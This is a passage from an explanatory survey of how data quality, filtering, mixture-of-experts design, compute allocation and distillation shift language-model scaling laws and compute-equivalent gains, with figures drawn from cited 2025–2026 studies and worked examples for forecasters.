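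Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, worked with real ones. They made 23 datasets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite it. They trained more than 2,000 models of up to 8 billion parameters and fitted a separate scaling law to each dataset. This is the kind of test that Liu and Gore's theory needs, with models that differ in data and little else. Some of the fits for successive filters were:

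| Filters applied | Exponent for data | Exponent for compute | Floor of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how predictable the text is) | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| The same, plus offensive content | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| The same, plus garbled text | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| All three, plus low-ranked web pages | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| All three, plus exact duplicates | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Ardalani and colleagues conclude that data changes exponents as well as coefficients. If the gap between 0.10 and 0.13 is real, and the curves are otherwise the same, each thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain from the better dataset by about 4.9. But as filtering gets stricter, the compute exponent rises at one step and falls at the next. Ardalani and colleagues note that the shifts in the fitted constants don't always match the predictions of existing theories.

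But some of these differences could come from the fitting. The coefficient and exponent are closely correlated across the datasets, as they would be if noise in the fit moved both. Raising an exponent by 0.01 without changing the loss at 10^21 FLOP requires a coefficient 1.6 times as large. A very low fitted floor also lowers the exponent, because more of the loss counts as reducible and that part then shrinks by a smaller percentage as compute grows. Ardalani and colleagues report floors of 1.41 to 1.53 and data exponents of 0.29 to 0.34 for their comparison of natural and synthetic text. These exponents are close to the one third that Liu and Gore predict for every dataset, while those in the table are well below it. The experiment makes it less likely that all datasets share one exponent, but it doesn't rule that out.

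Their estimates of compute savings need similar caution. Removing exact duplicates left 83% of the data and, according to the fitted curves, made compute 100 times as efficient. Training on data deduplicated under the loosest definition then took a tenth as much compute as training on data with only exact duplicates removed. Together, these figures imply a 1,000-fold gain over no deduplication, but the reported gain is 300-fold. The savings come from curves that extend far beyond the trained models. The finding that the curves often cross is more dependable, and it means that the dataset that does best in a small trial may not do best at the intended budget. The best division of compute between parameters and tokens also depends on the dataset. At the compute budget of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the optimal number of tokens per parameter differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182.

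Work on data pruning had suggested that an even larger change was possible. According to Ardalani and colleagues, Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that choosing examples adaptively during training can beat the usual power law and approach exponential improvement. Each halving of the reducible error requires multiplying the data by a constant factor under a power law, but only adding a constant number of examples under exponential improvement. Shifting the old curve could not reproduce this change. Ardalani and colleagues filtered each dataset once, before training, so they didn't test adaptive selection.

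A single number for quality is also inadequate because a text's value evidently depends on the rest of the mixture and on the filter's side effects, as well as on how good the text looks. Many filters use a classifier that scores web pages by their resemblance to a trusted high-quality set. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a model trained on pages filtered this way scored 53.8%, while one trained directly on a trusted set scored 50.1%, even though that set was large enough to avoid repetition.

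### Filtering against quantity

Every filter also reduces the supply of text. The public datasets from DataComp-LM, a 2024 project on finding better training sets, show how large the reduction can be. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, describe its pool as 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text from before 2023. Its recommended dataset, DCLM-Baseline, contains the roughly 3.8 trillion tokens left after removing duplicates and low-scoring pages. When a developer has enough compute to train on only a small part of the pool, it makes sense to choose the best part. A developer with enough compute to train on the whole pool has to choose between using new text of lower quality and repeating the good text.

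Mohri and colleagues studied this choice at small scale. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from the pool, applied five standard filters to it and trained models of up to 1 billion parameters for many passes over each version. They measured loss on three other collections of cleaned or synthetic text, which if anything favours the filters. The unfiltered sample gave the worst loss with little compute, but the best with a lot of compute and at least 330 million parameters. The largest models even benefited from some deliberately bad text. Adding documents with their words in random order eventually lowered the loss of a 330-million-parameter model, except in a run with eight times as much shuffled text as real text, which was still improving when it stopped.

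The compute at which unfiltered text overtakes filtered text rises with the size of the pool. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb, a filter that keeps 13% of the tokens, after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to the whole 240 trillion tokens in two ways and predict a crossing near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest known pretraining runs. The exact figure deserves little trust because the extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in pool size. The direction still matters for forecasting, because the gain from a fixed filter shrinks as compute grows and eventually falls below 1, so small trials overstate it.

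Other experiments gave different results on how to balance filtering against repetition. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), the most favourable to filtering, reports that German models trained repeatedly on a dense, strictly filtered subset kept a clear lead over models that saw only new random text, well beyond four passes. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), however, unfiltered text without repetition beat strictly filtered text with repetition, and something between the two was probably better than either. Mohri and colleagues also found filters ahead at low compute, so these results may reflect different points along the same trade-off. Mixture-of-experts models also overfit more to repeated data than dense models do, so a developer who changes the architecture may need to change the filter too.

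Repetition can also mislead a developer who tests a data mixture on small runs first, as is usual. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to about four passes over a dataset were as good as new data, with diminishing returns after that. Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens of excellent text and makes it a tenth of the mixture. A trial on 10 billion tokens uses a tenth of the excellent text once, while the full run on 1 trillion tokens goes through all of it ten times. The proportions are the same, but the trial doesn't include the repetition that will limit the full run. To avoid this, the developer could use a proportionally smaller subset of the excellent text in the trial, so that both runs repeat their text equally often.

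### More from the same text

If new text is running out, a developer can change the training method to get more out of the old text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, limited themselves to 200 million tokens and spent as much compute as they liked. The standard recipe began to overfit when they increased either the number of passes or the size of the model, and its best loss was 3.75. They then made three changes:

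- They raised weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, to as much as 30 times the usual setting. Loss then fell steadily with model size, toward an estimated limit of 3.43.
- They trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. With models of 300 million parameters, the limit was 3.34.
- They combined larger models with larger ensembles, for a limit of 3.17.

The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to reach the loss of 3.17 projected for an infinitely large ensemble of infinitely large models. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. Running an ensemble takes more compute than running one of its members, but distilling eight models into one of the same size as each member kept 83% of the improvement. The teacher was trained on the same 200 million tokens, so the saving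 did not depend on a stronger outside model.

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. Their recipes had nearly the same exponent for data, 0.23 to 0.24, and similar floors. If the exponents and floors are in fact equal, a better recipe reduces the data needed by the same factor at every scale. No amount of compute would have brought the standard recipe to the five-model ensemble's loss with the same text, so a compute-equivalent gain may have no finite value when data are the bottleneck. A chart of loss against compute can therefore mislead by making the ensemble seem very inefficient, since it took nearly 50 times the compute of the best standard run by the 6ND estimate.

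Synthetic text is the other way to increase the supply of training data. Ardalani and colleagues had a language model rewrite web pages as questions and answers, textbook chapters or clearer prose. Mixtures of natural and rewritten text consistently beat either kind alone, but the best proportion changed with compute. Their fits imply a compute exponent of 0.17 for natural text and 0.20 for a mixture with two thirds question-and-answer text. That mixture also had the highest loss floor, 1.53 against 1.42 for natural text, so on these curves natural text would eventually reach a lower loss. They trained on no more than 200 billion tokens, while commercial developers train on trillions. Patel and Han left synthetic data out of their experiment and consider its value an open question, and the future pace of pretraining may depend on the answer.

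### The error from ignoring data

At the scale of Patel and Han's experiment, a forecaster in 2019 might have predicted that a 2025 model with 10^19 FLOP would score 50% on a benchmark where each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 to the logit. If the architecture stayed the same and only the data improved, the 12.0-fold gain would raise the score to 83%. A forecaster whose 50% prediction correctly allowed for the 3.7-fold gain from models would have missed by less, because a joint gain of about 15-fold leaves a factor of 4, which would raise the score to 71%. Over two years instead of six, a 1.51-fold data gain each year would raise the score from 50% to 63%.

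The figure of 12 shouldn't be used unadjusted in a forecast for a frontier model. Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that the part due to filtering would be smaller for such a model. The part due to corpus size would be larger. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText could supply without repetition. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 1.8 trillion, or 200 passes over OpenWebText. A forecast that held the 2019 corpus fixed would describe a model that hardly anyone would train, and more compute probably couldn't make up for the lack of data.

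Assuming that data will keep improving at 1.51 a year is also risky for another reason. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that past improvements mostly brought training data closer to the best that human experts can produce. Beyond that level, developers have to create better examples instead of finding or buying them. This is harder, so Forethought expects a one-time slowdown in progress. It also says that data in many areas are already close to the human level. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

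## Experiments on architecture and compute allocation

Most theories of scaling predict that an ordinary change of architecture acts as a constant compute multiplier. Experiments support this for many small improvements to the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The evidence on mixture-of-experts models is unsettled. The prediction seems to fail for two older changes, the move from LSTM networks to transformers and a new rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text.

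### Two sizes for one model

A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer lets every token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a dense model, all tokens go through the same feed-forward network. An MoE layer has many such networks, called experts, and a router that assigns tokens to them. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, use a version that works as follows, apart from some random noise in the selection:

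1. The router multiplies the token's internal representation by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. It adds a correction that favours experts with too few tokens so far, because training becomes unstable when a few experts get most of the text.
3. It sends the token to the K experts with the highest corrected scores.
4. It adds up their outputs, weighted by the uncorrected scores.

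One further expert, the shared expert, processes every token.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has two sizes, its total parameter count and the number of parameters active for each token. Ling-mini-beta, from the Chinese company Ant Group, has 17.5 billion parameters in total, of which 0.85 billion are active. Each of its MoE layers has 384 routed experts and uses 12 of them, plus a shared expert, for each token. The usual 6ND estimate for training it on a trillion tokens is 5 × 10^21 FLOP with active parameters and 10^23 with total parameters.

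A dense scaling law takes a single parameter count, N, and neither the active nor the total count of a mixture-of-experts model is the right value for it. Ling-mini-beta performs about as well as a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, which is more than its active count but less than its total count. Researchers have responded by adding variables. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) uses five, and notes that their effects on loss depend on one another and are not always monotonic. According to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), the 6ND estimate with active parameters also systematically underestimates compute, because it leaves out operations that involve no parameters.

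### Efficiency leverage

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters to measure what they call *efficiency leverage*, the compute a dense model needs divided by the compute an MoE model needs for the same loss. This is a compute-equivalent gain with the dense model as the old recipe. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each architecture. They also found that at any given budget, an MoE model does best with fewer operations per token and more text than a dense one. Their formula for the gain is

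EL = Â^(α + β·log G + γ·(log G)²), where α = a + d·log C

- A is the activation ratio, the share of experts that process each token. Â is A plus about 0.016, which makes the gain level off in extremely sparse models.
- G is the granularity, which rises as a developer divides the layer into smaller, more numerous experts. The best values were between 8 and 12.
- C is the compute budget. The fitted d is −0.076, and because Â is below 1, a more negative exponent means a larger gain.

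The fitted constants reproduce the published predictions if the logarithms are base 10 for compute and base 2 for granularity. With 3.1% of experts active and a granularity of 12, the gain is 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP, 7.2 at 10^22 and 11.5 at 10^24. The gain grows by about 26% with each tenfold increase in compute, so a developer who treated the value measured at 10^20 FLOP as constant would underestimate the gain at 10^24 by a factor of 2.5.

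Tian and colleagues fitted the formula only to gains below 6, and it predicted the larger gains well. However, the runs behind these comparisons used at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP, so they tested the formula on more efficient designs but hardly on larger compute budgets.

Tian and colleagues also ran a test at a larger budget, training Ling-mini-beta and the 6.1-billion-parameter dense model on the same trillion tokens. The dense model took 7.2 times as much compute. The final losses differed by about 0.01, and the paper is inconsistent about which was lower. On the invented loss curve used earlier, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to roughly a quarter of the compute, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 6 to 9. The formula gives only 4.9 for this design at 3 × 10^20 FLOP. This suggests that the gain grows with compute, but a single pair of models is weak evidence.

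The benchmark averages were also close, at 45.5% for the MoE model and 44.0% for the dense one, but some individual scores were far apart. The MoE model scored 12 points lower on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 16 points higher on HumanEval-Plus, a programming test. A forecaster who used a curve fitted to dense models to predict the MoE model's scores from its loss could have been badly wrong on either benchmark.

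MoE models can also underperform dense ones in small trials. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), MoE models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense models after 200 million tokens but better after 4 billion. With 20 million active parameters, the same reversal occurred between 400 million and 2 billion tokens. Anyone who ran only the shorter trials would have rejected MoE. These runs don't show whether the MoE models needed more compute or more tokens per parameter, since both increased together.

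The same ambiguity affects older results. In 2022, Clark and colleagues concluded that the advantage of MoE models fades beyond a certain size. Tian and colleagues point out that Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, which probably left the MoE models undertrained.

### Whether the gain keeps growing

Zoubeirou a Mayaki's worst-case bounds give MoE models the same exponents as dense ones, but they don't strictly contradict a gain that grows with compute, because the error itself can fall faster than its upper bound. In the paper's own small experiments, adding experts to smaller pools raised the loss, as the bounds suggest, but increasing the pool from 16 to 64, with 4 active per token, lowered it from 2.73 to 2.37. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes this improvement to experts specialising. Both results come from adding experts at a fixed budget, though, so they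 don't test Tian and colleagues' claim that the gain grows with compute even when the share of active experts stays the same.

A third scaling law points the other way. Sarkar and colleagues trained MoE models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters and fitted

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + j/((1−S)^δ·N^γ·G^η) + e

Here N is the total parameter count, S is the fraction of parameters that are inactive for a given token, and G again measures how finely the experts are divided. On the largest held-out models, the typical error was below 0.01. The term c/(1−S)^λ doesn't shrink as N and D grow, so a sparser model has a higher loss floor. With the fitted constants and G = 4, going from 50% to 95% inactive parameters is worth about a fourfold increase in compute at 10^20 FLOP but only 2.4-fold at 10^24. Sarkar and colleagues warn that their data determine most of the constants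 only in combination, so this decline could easily be an artefact of the fit.

The published runs therefore don't show whether the gain from a fixed MoE design grows, stays constant or shrinks at the scale of commercial models. A developer could test this by training a dense model on 10^24 FLOP, then training MoE models of one fixed design at several smaller budgets, with the best settings for each budget, and finding which of them matches the dense model's loss. By Tian and colleagues' formula, the design with 3.1% of experts active should need about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If the gain stays at 4.6, its value at 10^20 FLOP, the design should need 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and if the gain shrinks, it should need more. On the invented curve, a factor of two in compute changes the loss by about 0.02, which is several times the error of the Delphi forecast.

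If developers make models sparser as they scale them up, the gain will grow with scale in practice, even if it is constant for any fixed design. At 10^22 FLOP and a granularity of 12, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a gain of 3.6 with 12.5% of the experts active and 7.2 with 3.1% active. A forecaster would therefore have to know how sparse the next models will be.

### Sparsity on real hardware

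If FLOP were the only constraint, developers would make their models as sparse as they could. In Sarkar and colleagues' law, the best achievable loss at a fixed FLOP budget falls steadily as sparsity increases, up to about 98% inactive parameters, the highest sparsity in their data.

However, developers pay for time on chips, and sparse models use chips less efficiently. Because the experts sit on different chips, tokens must travel between them, and each expert then processes a small batch, which wastes much of a chip's capacity. Sarkar and colleagues estimate that, on 512 chips, the sparsest configuration takes 1.70 times as long per useful FLOP as the least sparse one, and that the time differs by a factor of 2.66 between the coarsest and finest experts.

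On a cluster of 32 Nvidia B200 chips, the design with the lowest loss per FLOP is too slow to finish training in five days. The best feasible design is less sparse, and its predicted loss is 0.031 lower than the sparsest design would reach in the same time. In reported training runs of up to 250 billion total parameters, the ranking of designs reversed, as predicted, when they were compared by hardware time instead of FLOP.

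An MoE design therefore gains less per hour of chip time than per FLOP. If a model with a 7.2-fold gain in FLOP took 1.7 times as long per FLOP as its dense counterpart, the gain in chip time would be 4.2-fold. A forecaster who starts from a developer's spending or stock of chips should use the smaller figure. The best sparsity also depends on the cluster, so a developer who buys faster connections between chips may change the architecture.

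### Small improvements to the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of less dramatic changes. Starting from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one component at a time with an older version and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest architectural gain came from applying normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range) before each layer instead of after it. This reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer way of encoding token positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by a factor of 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5%. Together, all the innovations they tested reduced compute by less than a factor of ten.

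The gains also overlap. Multiplying the individual gains from the LSTM to the modern transformer gives 21.7, but the joint gain was only 7.9. (Elsewhere the paper gives 16.7 and 6.3, nearly the same ratio.) For four improvements within the transformer, the product was 3.4 and the joint gain was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component hurts performance more in a modern design than in its original one. If so, reverting one component at a time would exaggerate the value of each improvement.

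A forecaster who multiplies published gains together will therefore probably overestimate the total. If each of the 36 innovations that Barnett catalogued in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 saved 10% of the compute on its own, multiplying the savings would give a 44-fold gain, but the real gain could be far smaller. In addition, Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing an improvement tend to report larger gains for it than later papers do.

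They then trained models of several sizes to see whether these gains change with scale. The fitted exponent for compute was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for one with the four older components. They treat the difference as negligible and the gains as constant. That is reasonable over the range they tested, but if the fitted exponents were exact, the gain would grow by 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, or by a factor of 1.7 over five such increases.

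### Dividing compute between parameters and text

Developers can also get more from a fixed amount of compute by dividing it differently between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute (C) for larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in the work that produced Chinchilla, found that the two should grow at roughly equal rates. For 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula gives 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens.

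Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change by assuming that Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula is correct and putting both divisions of compute into it. Their equation gives these values:

| Compute (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 |
| 10^25 | 46 |

The two rules happen to agree at 10^19 FLOP, so a developer who compared them there would have seen no reason to switch. The gain from switching is calculated, and its value at 10^25 FLOP is extrapolated. It grows because rules with different exponents move further apart with scale, so the wrong one wastes an increasing share of the compute. Switching rules changes the shape of the scaling curve without requiring a new architecture or new data.

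### From LSTMs to transformers

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can refer back to earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both on C4, a public collection of web text, using LSTMs with up to about 20 million parameters and transformers with up to about 29 million. The scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

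They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute budget they use for the 2023 comparison. At that budget, moving from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold and the smaller improvements 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. Because the gains multiply, each one's share is measured by its logarithm. The two changes whose gains grow with scale, the move to transformers and the Chinchilla rule, account for 88% of the total by this measure.

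The paper's abstract gives a higher total, the 6,930-fold figure mentioned earlier in connection with data. The total calculated in the text is smaller by a factor of 6.5 than the 22,000-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues that the paper set out to explain. Better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could account for the difference.

An error in the exponents is a serious possibility. The largest transformers took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train by the 6ND estimate, so the extrapolation covers a factor of more than 60,000 in compute. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, inside the range they had measured. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they didn't fix the curves at that point, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold,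 but that method also moves the curves away from the losses they observed.

The statistical error of the fits is much smaller than 25% of the gap. The greater risk is that the LSTMs were poorly tuned, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. The set-up also updated the LSTMs on stretches of only 32 tokens, while the transformers learned from sequences of 128. That difference, more than the architecture, could have flattened the LSTM curve. Gundlach and colleagues did test a second layer, which made the LSTM worse, and they cite earlier work on speech in which transformers also had the steeper curve.

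If the difference is real, it counts against theories in which the data alone determine the exponent, because both architectures learned from the same text. It would also mean that developers of small models have gained much less from algorithmic progress than frontier developers. At a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the measured gain is 7.9-fold. Adding rough estimates for MoE, better datasets and better tokenizers raises it to 76-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that at 10^16 FLOP the algorithmic gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years.

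### Progress depends on the baseline

When a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the old recipe chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined series of MoE transformers that share one recipe but use increasing amounts of compute. The compute-equivalent gain rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against dense transformers.

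The LSTM curve is flatter, so an LSTM needs a growing multiple of the compute to reach the same performance. This widening gap is measured as algorithmic progress, even though nobody invents anything during these years. The dense transformer's curve is parallel to the MoE curve, so the gap between them doesn't change.

The curves are parallel because Gundlach and colleagues ran no MoE experiments and assumed a constant MoE gain of 2, taken from older comparisons. That value is plausible for older designs, since Tian and colleagues' formula gives 2.2 at 10^20 FLOP with an eighth of the experts active and a granularity of 2. But under the same formula, the gain grows with compute. The 63% figure implies that compute grows about 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate the gain over dense transformers for a design with 3.1% of experts active would rise by about 14% a year. If the gain instead shrank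 with scale, as in Sarkar and colleagues' law, yearly progress against dense transformers would be negative. In all these cases, the rate of progress still depends heavily on the baseline.

The mistake matters most when a forecaster applies a rate of progress measured against one recipe to a curve fitted to another. Suppose a curve for dense transformers predicts that a model three years from now will score 50% on a benchmark where each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 to the logit of the score. The forecaster assumes that better algorithms increase effective compute by 63% a year, or 4.3-fold over the three years, and raises the forecast to 72%. If developers had adopted MoE before the three years began and changed nothing else, only MoE's constant twofold gain would apply, and the model would score 61%.

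## Experiments on distillation from stronger models

Distillation draws on compute spent on a different model, whereas a better architecture gets more out of the compute in a model's own training run. The effect on benchmark scores can be very large. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the usual chat version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B a score of 15.2% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students. A version fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scores 69.7%. Both versions have the same pretraining compute. If each tenfold increase in compute added 1.5 to the logit of the score, the improvement would match the effect of 50 times as much compute. Some of it comes from inference compute, though, because the distilled version writes out long reasoning before it answers.

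### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pretraining, the loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A student that matches its teacher's output probabilities has a richer target, the teacher's whole distribution over possible next tokens:

loss = −Σ p_T(a)·log p_S(a)

Here p_T(a) and p_S(a) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token a, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives 80% to Canberra, 15% to Sydney and 5% to Melbourne. Ordinary text would supply only the word Canberra, while the teacher's probabilities also show which wrong answers are plausible.

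Training on a teacher's written answers requires only text. A developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, usually discards wrong or garbled answers, and fine-tunes the student on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction. An answer that includes the teacher's intermediate steps is called a *reasoning trace*. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed R1, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples from R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

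The weakness of this method is that the student practises only on text the teacher wrote. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by an American AI company, explains how errors then build up. A student that makes an early mistake its teacher would never make is suddenly continuing a kind of text that it hasn't trained on. On-policy distillation avoids this by using the student's own attempts:

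1. The student writes an attempt at the problem.
2. The teacher processes the attempt in a single pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token.
3. Each token gets a penalty of log p_S − log p_T.
4. The training algorithm makes heavily penalised tokens less likely.

A token to which the student assigned a probability of 60% and the teacher 6% has a penalty of ln 10, or 2.3. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a student with 4 billion parameters treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The large penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from what came before. Reinforcement learning usually gives a whole attempt a single score for being right or wrong, which contains far less information about where the mistake was.

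### A scaling law for students

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied probability matching in pretraining. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Their law predicts the student's loss, L_S, from the student's parameters N_S, the number of tokens it trains on, D_S, and the teacher's loss, L_T. The teacher's size and training data matter only through its loss. In condensed form, the law is

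L_S = L_T + g·(A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

The factor g is a broken power law of the kind Caballero and colleagues devised. It grows as the teacher's loss falls and also depends on the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training. The predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

Because all the constants are positive, the formula never predicts a student loss below the teacher's, although some students in the experiments did beat their teachers. For a fixed teacher, the teacher's loss, L_T, is therefore the lower limit of the student's predicted loss, and it is higher than the limit for ordinary training. As the student gets more compute, the gain from distillation shrinks and ordinary training eventually does better, which Busbridge and colleagues also found in their measurements. Larger students need more compute before ordinary training catches up.

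So far, the teacher has cost nothing. With the usual approximations, the full count is

FLOP ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

The three terms are the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher over the student's training text, and to train the teacher, which has N_T parameters and was trained on D_T tokens. For a student with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and a teacher with 8 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens, the terms are 0.6, 1.6 and 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP, so training the student takes 6% of the total.

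When Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute used to train the teacher, the best distilled student always had a higher loss than a model of the same size trained directly with the same total compute. A developer who wants one model and has no teacher is therefore better off training it directly. Distillation is the better choice if the teacher already exists, will teach many students, or will be useful in its own right, as long as the student's compute stays below the level at which direct training does equally well.

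Busbridge and colleagues say this result should be expected, since distillation would otherwise beat fitting the data directly. That reasoning assumes compute is the scarce resource. Kim and colleagues limited the text instead. They had a 300-million-parameter model generate more text, then trained a new model of the same size from scratch on a mixture of the generated and original text, and this student outperformed its teacher. The student they distilled from eight models outperformed even the limit they had estimated for a single model of any size.

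### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

In the distillation law, a better teacher lowers L_T but increases g, so the student falls further short of the teacher. Suppose a teacher with a loss of 2.40 produces a student that is 0.20 worse, at 2.60. A better teacher, with a loss of 2.20, might produce a student that is 0.45 worse, at 2.65. Busbridge and colleagues observed this *capacity gap* in their experiments. Better teachers' probabilities were harder for the student to match, and eventually this difficulty outweighed the teacher's advantage. They attribute the gap to a difference in learning capacity, of which a difference in size is only one cause.

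Reasoning traces can cause a similar problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "small model learnability gap", in which small students learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long, elaborate reasoning. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher model answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained one set of students on the reasoning traces and another on the short answers. With mathematical training data, traces raised a 14-billion-parameter student's average on open-ended mathematics from 66.3% to 81.3%, but lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter student's from 14.5% to 9.2%.

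The largest available teacher may not be the best one for a given student. Thinking Machines Lab found that an 8-billion-parameter student did slightly better with an 8-billion-parameter teacher than with a 32-billion-parameter one. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), an openly documented post-training project, also concludes that compatibility between teacher and student matters more than the teacher's size. Forecasters therefore can't assume each improvement in the best models will carry over to small ones.

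### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek reported that its distilled models did better than small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen team made a more controlled comparison. They took one 8-billion-parameter model already trained on teachers' answers and trained it further with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and programming questions.

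| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | Not reported |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Reinforcement learning used ten times the GPU hours of distillation and still performed worse. However, those hours don't include training the teacher, and the Qwen team's large models had been through reinforcement learning themselves. The comparison shows that passing on a skill takes less compute than producing it, once a teacher already has the skill.

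The Qwen team also claim that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. Their evidence is that distillation raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 AIME and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 AIME. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so the claim is based on one more solved problem in each year.

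Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Qwen experiment and counted the FLOP used. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 60% on the 2024 AIME after training on a teacher's answers to 400,000 questions. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%, using 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP including the teacher's grading. By extrapolation, training on written answers would have needed another 1.6 million questions to achieve the same improvement. That would take 9 times as much compute as on-policy distillation if the answers already exist, and about 30 times as much if the teacher has to write them. Including the first 400,000 questions, which both methods need, reduces these ratios to 3.5 and 4.4. None of these figures include the compute used to train the teacher.

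Training on reasoning traces also takes more compute, since they are 5 to 20 times as long as short answers. At equal training compute, Boizard and colleagues found that training a larger student on short answers usually worked better than training a smaller one on traces. Traces became competitive only on open-ended tasks, for students of at least 7 billion parameters. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on short answers matched a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces, using a fifth of the training compute. That figure can only refer to fine-tuning, because the larger model needs more than twice as much compute to pretrain on the same text.

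In the same experiment, a 3-billion-parameter student fine-tuned on reasoning traces scored 55.4% on open-ended mathematics, while a 14-billion-parameter student fine-tuned on short answers scored 53.6%. If both were pretrained on the same amount of text, traces helped at least as much as a 4.7-fold increase in pretraining compute would have. An outsider who plots scores against pretraining compute would therefore see a large gain from traces, even though they often did worse than short answers when Boizard and colleagues compared the two by fine-tuning compute.

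### Which compute to count

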